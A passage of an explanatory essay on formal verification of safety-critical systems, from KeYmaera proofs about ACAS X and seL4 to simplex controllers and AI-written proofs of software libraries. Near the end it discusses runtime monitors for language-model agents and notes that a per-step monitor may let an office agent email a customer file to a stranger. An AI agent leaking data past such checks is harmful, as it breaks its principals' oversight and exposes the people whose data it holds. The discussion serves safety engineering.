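The first, which he took from the computer scientist John Rushby, is to keep track of every assumption and what depends on it. Unwritten assumptions tend to do the most damage, as with the hidden obstacles. The second is to test a model for plausibility by trying to prove ordinary facts about it, for instance that a train can reach the next station. Such tests catch modelling mistakes that leave the program with no possible runs, in which case "safe after every run" is true only because there are no runs.

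Other researchers whom Muehlhauser interviewed put more weight on deriving a controller than on checking one, though deriving one still requires a good model. In *Anil Nerode on hybrid systems control*, Nerode, of Cornell, who founded the field with Wolf Kohn, said their main interest was extracting controllers from a description of the system and a specification of its performance. They had done so commercially in some cases, but the mathematics and the amount of computation had held the field back. In *Wolf Kohn on hybrid systems control*, Kohn said they build safety rules into the model from which they construct the controller, but that this works only in semi-closed systems that change little. In more open systems, he wanted software agents to predict failures and design repairs while the system runs, which means verifying new controllers in near real time. In *Domitilla del Vecchio on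 hybrid control for autonomous vehicles*, Del Vecchio, who designs safety systems for cars at MIT, said that with human drivers one should aim for a probability of safety, because only statistics describe how people drive. One of her experiments had a success rate of 96.9%, and car companies often accept a small percentage of collisions in exchange for overriding the driver less often.

### What the proofs found in ACAS X

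ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It looks up its advice in a huge table of scores and interpolates between the entries. Its designers want to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The table was too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out the positions and speeds from which following each piece of advice avoids a near collision. They proved these "safe regions" correct in KeYmaera and compared them with the advice at all 648.6 billion points of the table. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or "unresolvable", meaning that no available advice met the safety conditions. At the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion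 points, the table's advice failed the conditions although other advice would have met them.

In one of these cases, the pilot is climbing and would pass an oncoming aircraft safely. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", and levelling off leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

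The 97.7% includes the unresolvable points, so it is not a safety rate. Not every counterexample is dangerous, because the first analysis assumed that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, while the real system can correct its advice. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for a later correction, which reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot reacts. It also reports that the ACAS X team had independently found one such fault by simulation.

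Both analyses assume that the two aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. They also check only the points in the table, not the advice interpolated between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later dropped the straight-line assumption and let both aircraft make independent decisions. They proved that, under certain conditions, a manoeuvre that avoids the collision always exists, but this proof does not show whether ACAS X would choose it.

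### Watching for a wrong model

KeYmaera was itself a trusted component, a part whose errors could make the assurance false. Platzer explained in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) that the correctness of its verdicts depended on about 66,000 lines of code. His group started again with KeYmaera X, which reduced that number to about 2,000. Users still have to trust more than those 2,000 lines, because the proofs also rely on outside programs such as Mathematica for arithmetic. Other researchers have begun to rebuild the logic inside Lean, a general-purpose proof checker. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites one such project, dLean, from this year.

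Even with a smaller prover, a safety proof can rest on a false assumption, such as that the rails are dry. ModelPlex, another tool from Platzer's group, takes a proved model and produces a monitor, a formula that a computer evaluates while the machine runs. For the train, the monitor would accept a command to accelerate only if the remaining distance is at least SB, and a simple backup could brake otherwise. A monitor can also check the physics. After half a second of braking at 5 m/s², the train should be 2.5 m/s slower, and if it has lost only 2 m/s, the model is wrong. The monitor may detect this too late for the train to stop in time.

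Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Autoware's controller steers the car along a path planned by other software. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified model of the controller stays close to the path and can reach its target, then checked recordings of the real program against the model's assumptions. The car came within about 0.2–0.4 m of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. The program's agreement with the model was observed only in these runs, which were all simulations of a simple task on one map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. The proof also does not cover whether the planned path is safe, which depends on the software that detects pedestrians.

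### Neural networks as controllers

A monitor can also serve as a specification for a neural network. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a controller that has been proved safe but leaves some choice of action, such as "brake, or accelerate if there is room". They then try to prove that the network's output is one of the permitted choices for every relevant input. If they succeed, the original safety theorem also holds for the network, with no time limit, and nobody needs to understand its individual neurons. Tacchella and Pulina had also proved limits on a network's output, but here the limits come from a proof about the physics.

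Teuber and colleagues tested eight research networks that stand in for a table like the one in ACAS X, with one network for each piece of advice already in force. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two networks safe and found between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of failure in each of the other six. In one case, a network's advice changes from climbing to descending, which causes a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks proved safe for level flight had counterexamples. In a separate experiment, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in rare winds.

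The largest network they verified had 270 artificial neurons of the common "ReLU" type. That is enough for some control tasks, but today's language models are many orders of magnitude larger. The method also needs a precise definition of safe behaviour and a model of the physics, and nobody has either for a general-purpose assistant.

### Using language models to write proofs and models

Language models have recently begun to do the expert's part of this work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof, KeYmaera X reports where it fails, and GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again. They tested this on five problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's cooling system. With GPT-5, KeYmaera X proved all five, each within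 a budget of $24, while its own automation solved none. The cooling proof had taken a human expert about three days. Since KeYmaera X checks each proof, a mistake by GPT-5 wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

They also had GPT-5 derive controllers, as Nerode had hoped to do, and got verified solutions for four of the five problems. This weakens Nerode's point that the mathematics and computation hold the field back. But people had written all five models, so the results don't help answer Platzer's question of whether the model is right.

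The same group had also tested whether language models can write the formal models. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) turned 20 hard undergraduate problems about motion into a benchmark. For each problem, a language model had to translate an English description into a version of Platzer's logic extended to games between a controller and its environment. A checker then worked out what the formal version implies and compared this with the known answer. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, succeeded on 70% of the problems with five attempts at each. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. No system solved the six problems that o3 failed, although some of the translations may have been correct but too complicated for the checker.

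Their worked example shows how easily a model goes wrong. A point travels half a distance at one speed and the rest at two others, and the task is to find its average speed. A plausible formal version allowed each stage to last zero seconds, so the point never moved and any average speed counted as correct. After they fixed that, the textbook's answer also failed, because it depended on the unstated assumptions that the distance was not zero and the speeds were positive.

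Kabra and colleagues suggest that autonomous machines could one day write such models themselves in unfamiliar situations, which would be a direct reply to Levitt. Their checker could not support that use, because it requires the right answer in advance. A robot would have to compare its model's predictions with measurements before relying on the model to avoid a collision.

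## Schumann, Klein and Michael Fisher: proving part of a system

Platzer's group could use GPT-5 to write proofs without anyone having to trust it, because KeYmaera X's small core checked each one. Johann Schumann, a software researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, had separated proof writing from proof checking in the same way in a 2006 project to certify aerospace code. Gerwin Klein and Michael Fisher found other ways to avoid verifying a whole system. Klein's team verified the small program that all the others run on, and Fisher wanted to verify only the part that makes the high-level decisions.

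### Schumann's proof checker

Schumann described to MIRI a system in which a program generator takes a high-level description and writes code, with notes on what should be true at each point. A second tool turns the code and notes into "obligations", logical statements that are provable only if the code is safe. A theorem prover then looks for proofs of these obligations, and a separate proof checker tests the proofs step by step. The checked proofs serve as the certificate.

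Suppose the generated program reads ten sensor values, numbered 0 to 9, in a loop. The safety policy requires every index *i* to satisfy 0 ≤ i < length. The generator notes that the loop runs from 0 to 9, and the obligation is

(0 ≤ i ≤ 9 ∧ length = 10) → 0 ≤ i < length

A prover can settle this at once. If a fault in the generator makes the loop run to 10, the program reads past the end of the list. The obligation is then false for i = 10, so no valid proof exists. A false note wouldn't hide the fault, because other obligations require the loop to match its notes.

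The generator and the prover each have tens of thousands of lines of code, which Schumann said nobody could verify with the technology of the time. They did not need to be trusted, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. He used prime factors as his example. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, the last by 83, while checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. If a short verified program does that multiplication after every run, nobody has to verify the program that finds the factors.

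The proof checker can't detect a mistake in the safety policy. If someone types ≤ instead of < before "length", the faulty loop gets a valid certificate. Schumann said the system's practical bottleneck was the policy, together with the background facts that proofs may use. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and he assumed that the specification of any reasonably complex program has at least as many bugs as its code. These were rules of thumb, and he knew of no empirical test of how much safer formal methods make software. He thought an unbiased test would be very hard to carry out.

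He was most confident about short, well-understood properties, such as never dividing by zero and never writing past the end of a block of memory. For everything else, he also wanted testing, and monitors to catch unforeseen behaviour while the program runs.

### The collision over Überlingen

Schumann thought formal methods were strong enough for complex systems, and mentioned the automated trains on Line 14 of the Paris Metro. His example of their limits was TCAS, the collision-warning system that ACAS X was meant to replace. Researchers had specified and analysed TCAS in detail, but in July 2002 two aircraft that carried it collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had obeyed an air traffic controller who was telling them to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. The other crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed.

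A proof that the two units give compatible advice would have been correct that night, but compatible advice prevents a collision only if both crews follow it. Schumann included the pilots, the airline and an understaffed Swiss control centre in the "system" that failed. He said that predicting human behaviour when people and machines share control is a big unsolved issue.

He said full automation might have avoided this collision, but automated vehicles would still have to share roads and airspace with people, and many safety systems were easy to attack. He also described a Qantas A380 whose engine exploded in flight. The pilots received about 400 messages, some of which contradicted each other or would have been dangerous to follow. Even if engineers had verified each alarm separately, the crew could still have received the same messages.

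### A kernel written for proof

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. In 2009, a team led by Klein at NICTA, Australia's national computing research centre, proved that the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires. He told MIRI that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, whereas Linux has a few million. seL4 handles only tasks that require privileged access to the hardware, such as dividing up memory and deciding which programs may communicate with each other. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

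Klein thought it unlikely in 2014 that anyone would do a similar proof for code not written with verification in mind, though he said this could change in five to ten years. He also thought such "post-mortem verification" undesirable, because the proof attempt might uncover a serious problem when it was too late to change the design. Engineers who plan for proof from the start choose designs that make it easier to see why the system works, and Klein found that these were often more elegant too.

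Even so, verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Later proofs cost much less because the team could reuse the first one. The first proof had shown that the C code can do only what a simpler, more abstract specification allows. Years later, the team proved from the specification alone that seL4 enforces integrity, which means that programs can change only the data they have permission to change. Because of the first proof, this result also holds for the code. Klein said the integrity proof was 20 times less expensive than the original.

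Klein pointed out that this works only for properties that carry over from the specification to the code. Secrecy needs particular care. If a specification lets the kernel return any number in an unused field, code that always returns another program's password there would satisfy the specification and still leak the password.

A verified kernel also makes other proofs smaller. Klein imagined a device whose log file only one component may change. Engineers can put a small filter in front of the file system that refuses other programs' requests to write to the file. They then have to prove only that the filter is correct and that no program can bypass it, instead of proving that every other program leaves the file alone. The kernel can enforce the second condition. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine has a similar role, keeping customers' virtual machines apart, and *Developing provably correct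 Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes more recent proofs for key components of it.

Kathleen Fisher's DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), applied such ideas to vehicles. In an interview that Iskander (2018) posted as *Professor Kathleen Fisher*, she traced it to seL4 and a verified C compiler. In her own account, *DARPA's HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and vehicle experts then applied them to an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The programme aimed mainly to keep attackers out, whereas Schumann and Michael Fisher talked more about accidents. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kathleen Fisher*, professional hackers with full knowledge of the quadcopter broke into it quickly at the start but could not by the end.

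That is close to the before-and-after comparison Muehlhauser had asked Schumann about. But the researchers had also rebuilt the software, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The result also doesn't show that the quadcopter avoids trees.

### A simple controller in reserve

HACMS was also investigating what Klein called a simplex architecture, which has two controllers. A complex one flies the vehicle in normal conditions. A simple one, for which engineers can provide high assurance, checks only whether the vehicle is still within safe limits. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over and, for example, flies the vehicle home or lands it.

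The simple controller has to take over early enough. Suppose a drone flies at up to 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and must not cross a fence. It needs up to 10 m to stop. If the simple controller checks its position every half second, the drone may fly another 5 m before braking, so the takeover limit has to be 15 m before the fence. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody understands, because the only components that have to be trusted are the simple controller, the switch between the two, the position sensor, the brakes, and the kernel that stops the complex controller from interfering with the rest.

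Klein said that this doesn't work for everything. One of his own examples, "land safely in a free spot", requires the simple controller to recognize a free spot. If that takes a trained vision system, the vision system becomes a trusted component too.

Klein answered Levitt's argument about unmodelled events by saying that designers can deal with whole classes of events. A car, he said, only has to detect that something is in its way, not whether it is debris or a child, and it only has to drive a lot more safely than people do. But he added that, by definition, nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, and that such a system would have to be dealt with more as we deal with people.

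Klein's point is too strong if "unexpected" only means that nobody can predict the system's next action. We can prove that the drone stays on the right side of the fence without predicting its route. His point applies when nobody can state such a limit. For example, a general-purpose assistant's advice may do harm only after someone follows it, and no simple controller can measure how close the advice is to causing harm.

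To explain how much confidence a proof adds, Klein used John Rushby's distinction between the chance that a system is perfect and the chance that something in the world, such as an overheating part, makes it fail anyway. Proof improves only the first. Suppose that faulty software always fails, and that verification raises the chance of correct software from 90% to 99%. If outside problems make even perfect software fail half the time, overall success rises from 45% to 49.5%. If they cause failure in only one mission in a thousand, it rises from about 90% to about 99%. Klein concluded that verification helps most where engineers can describe both the system and its requirements precisely.

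### Fisher's rule-based agent

Michael Fisher, then a professor at the University of Liverpool, wanted the component that makes a machine's high-level decisions to be a "rational agent", a program with explicit reasons for its choices. Its rules refer to what it believes, what it wants and what it intends to do. In an unmanned aircraft, one rule might be to adopt a new route only if the agent believes the route is clear. A model checker can then go through the possible combinations of beliefs and establish

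□ (intends route → believes route is clear)

Because the agent ignores low-level detail, the checker avoids the huge number of states in the whole aircraft. Fisher told MIRI that rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but proofs about them do not scale as well. He hoped to need only 1,000 rules, or even 100, where a network needed 100,000 nodes.

This depends on the agent making the final decision, because the proof is of little use if another module can steer the aircraft directly. It also depends on the agent having true beliefs and good options. In Fisher's design, lower modules do the planning and the agent chooses among the plans they offer. If the planner labels a blocked route as clear, the aircraft can crash even though the agent follows its rules. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence that engineers were adopting such designs more often.

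He also wanted to verify more realistic requirements, such as an 80% chance that a robot answers within 30 seconds. At the time, his group could verify agents or probabilities, but not both together.

Fisher expected a logical agent to be able to fill the top role even in machines that approach human-like general reasoning. In the most capable AI agents of 2026, however, a large language model chooses the steps, so there is no list of rules for a model checker to search. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that pose significant risks and that engineers must understand the internal design. Engineers can understand Fisher's agent in this way, but not a large neural network.

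Fisher had also mentioned a "governor", a separate component that assesses a robot's actions before the robot takes them. That idea suits language models better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. For example, if an office agent is allowed to read customer files and send e-mail, a monitor that checks each action separately may let it send a file to a stranger. The survey also cites a study in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

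Armando Tacchella told MIRI that proof in advance would probably never be enough for strongly autonomous robots, partly because of state explosion and partly because most situations such robots meet are hard to describe beforehand. He wanted proof and testing during design, followed by lightweight monitors that check safety conditions while the robot runs. He also wanted robots with soft bodies, since a robot that can't hit hard needs less proof about where it moves.

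### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that industrial engineers seldom used formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, because proofs took so much work to write. He expected AI to change that. The result would essentially be Schumann's arrangement with a language model as the untrusted prover.

AI systems have since produced new mathematics with machine-checked proofs. In one example from *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an AI system working on its own found a new bound on a longstanding problem about the zeta function, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. In software, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

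By October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The specifications came from "fuzz tests", which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test implies a rule, that no input may crash the program, but can check it on only a sample of inputs. Claude proved the rule for every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply to particular entry points and to a model of the processor and of Linux.

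The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs that long, but a sound checker makes reading them unnecessary.

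These libraries were existing code not designed for proof, so the change that Klein thought possible within ten years came after about twelve. Most of the results are much weaker than Klein's, since a library that never crashes may still give wrong answers. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published standard. Klein's worry about finding problems too late mattered less here, because people can still change open-source code. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

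Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof about the library's unmodified machine code. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read past messages. A human guided the AI that wrote the specifications, and a proof counted only if Lean's small core accepted it as a proof of the approved specification.

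Proofs about machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler, because they hold even if the compiler translated the source incorrectly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working at that level. Leip's project combined AI models with expert guidance to cover an entire Linux process on widely used x86 processors. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a system, verified from the application down to the chip, that one specialist built with multiple AI agents. The paper does not assume that others could do the same.

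All of this concerns conventional software, including software that AI systems run on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components but not eliminate all risks. A proof that a server keeps intruders away from a language model does not restrict what the model writes.

### Whether specifications get easier too

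The Signal proofs still rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. That is three times the length of seL4's C code, and by Schumann's rule of thumb it would contain many bugs. The processor description is easier to trust than the security properties because engineers can compare it with a real chip and reuse it for other programs. There is no similar reference for testing the security properties.

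Specifications are easy to produce when someone has already written down what the program should do, as with fuzz tests and the zlib standard. Language models are less reliable at writing specifications themselves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects the evidence. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that does this kind of work, but the figures come from other groups. In one benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to model a particular database, Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the database's underlying method. In another study, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements past the proof checker's syntax and type checks, but only 60.5% of its versions had the right meaning.

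One of their examples shows how such an error can stay hidden. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool translated the claim faithfully except that it made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the translated claim can be proved. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

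Faster proofs do make it easier to catch mistakes like this. Before relying on a theorem, an engineer can ask the AI to prove that the theorem's conditions can be met, which fails immediately for 3ˣ = 5. The engineer can also put known bugs into a program and see whether it still meets the specification. When each proof took an expert days, few projects could run many such checks. These checks are the plausibility tests that Platzer recommended, and they find only the errors that someone thinks to look for.
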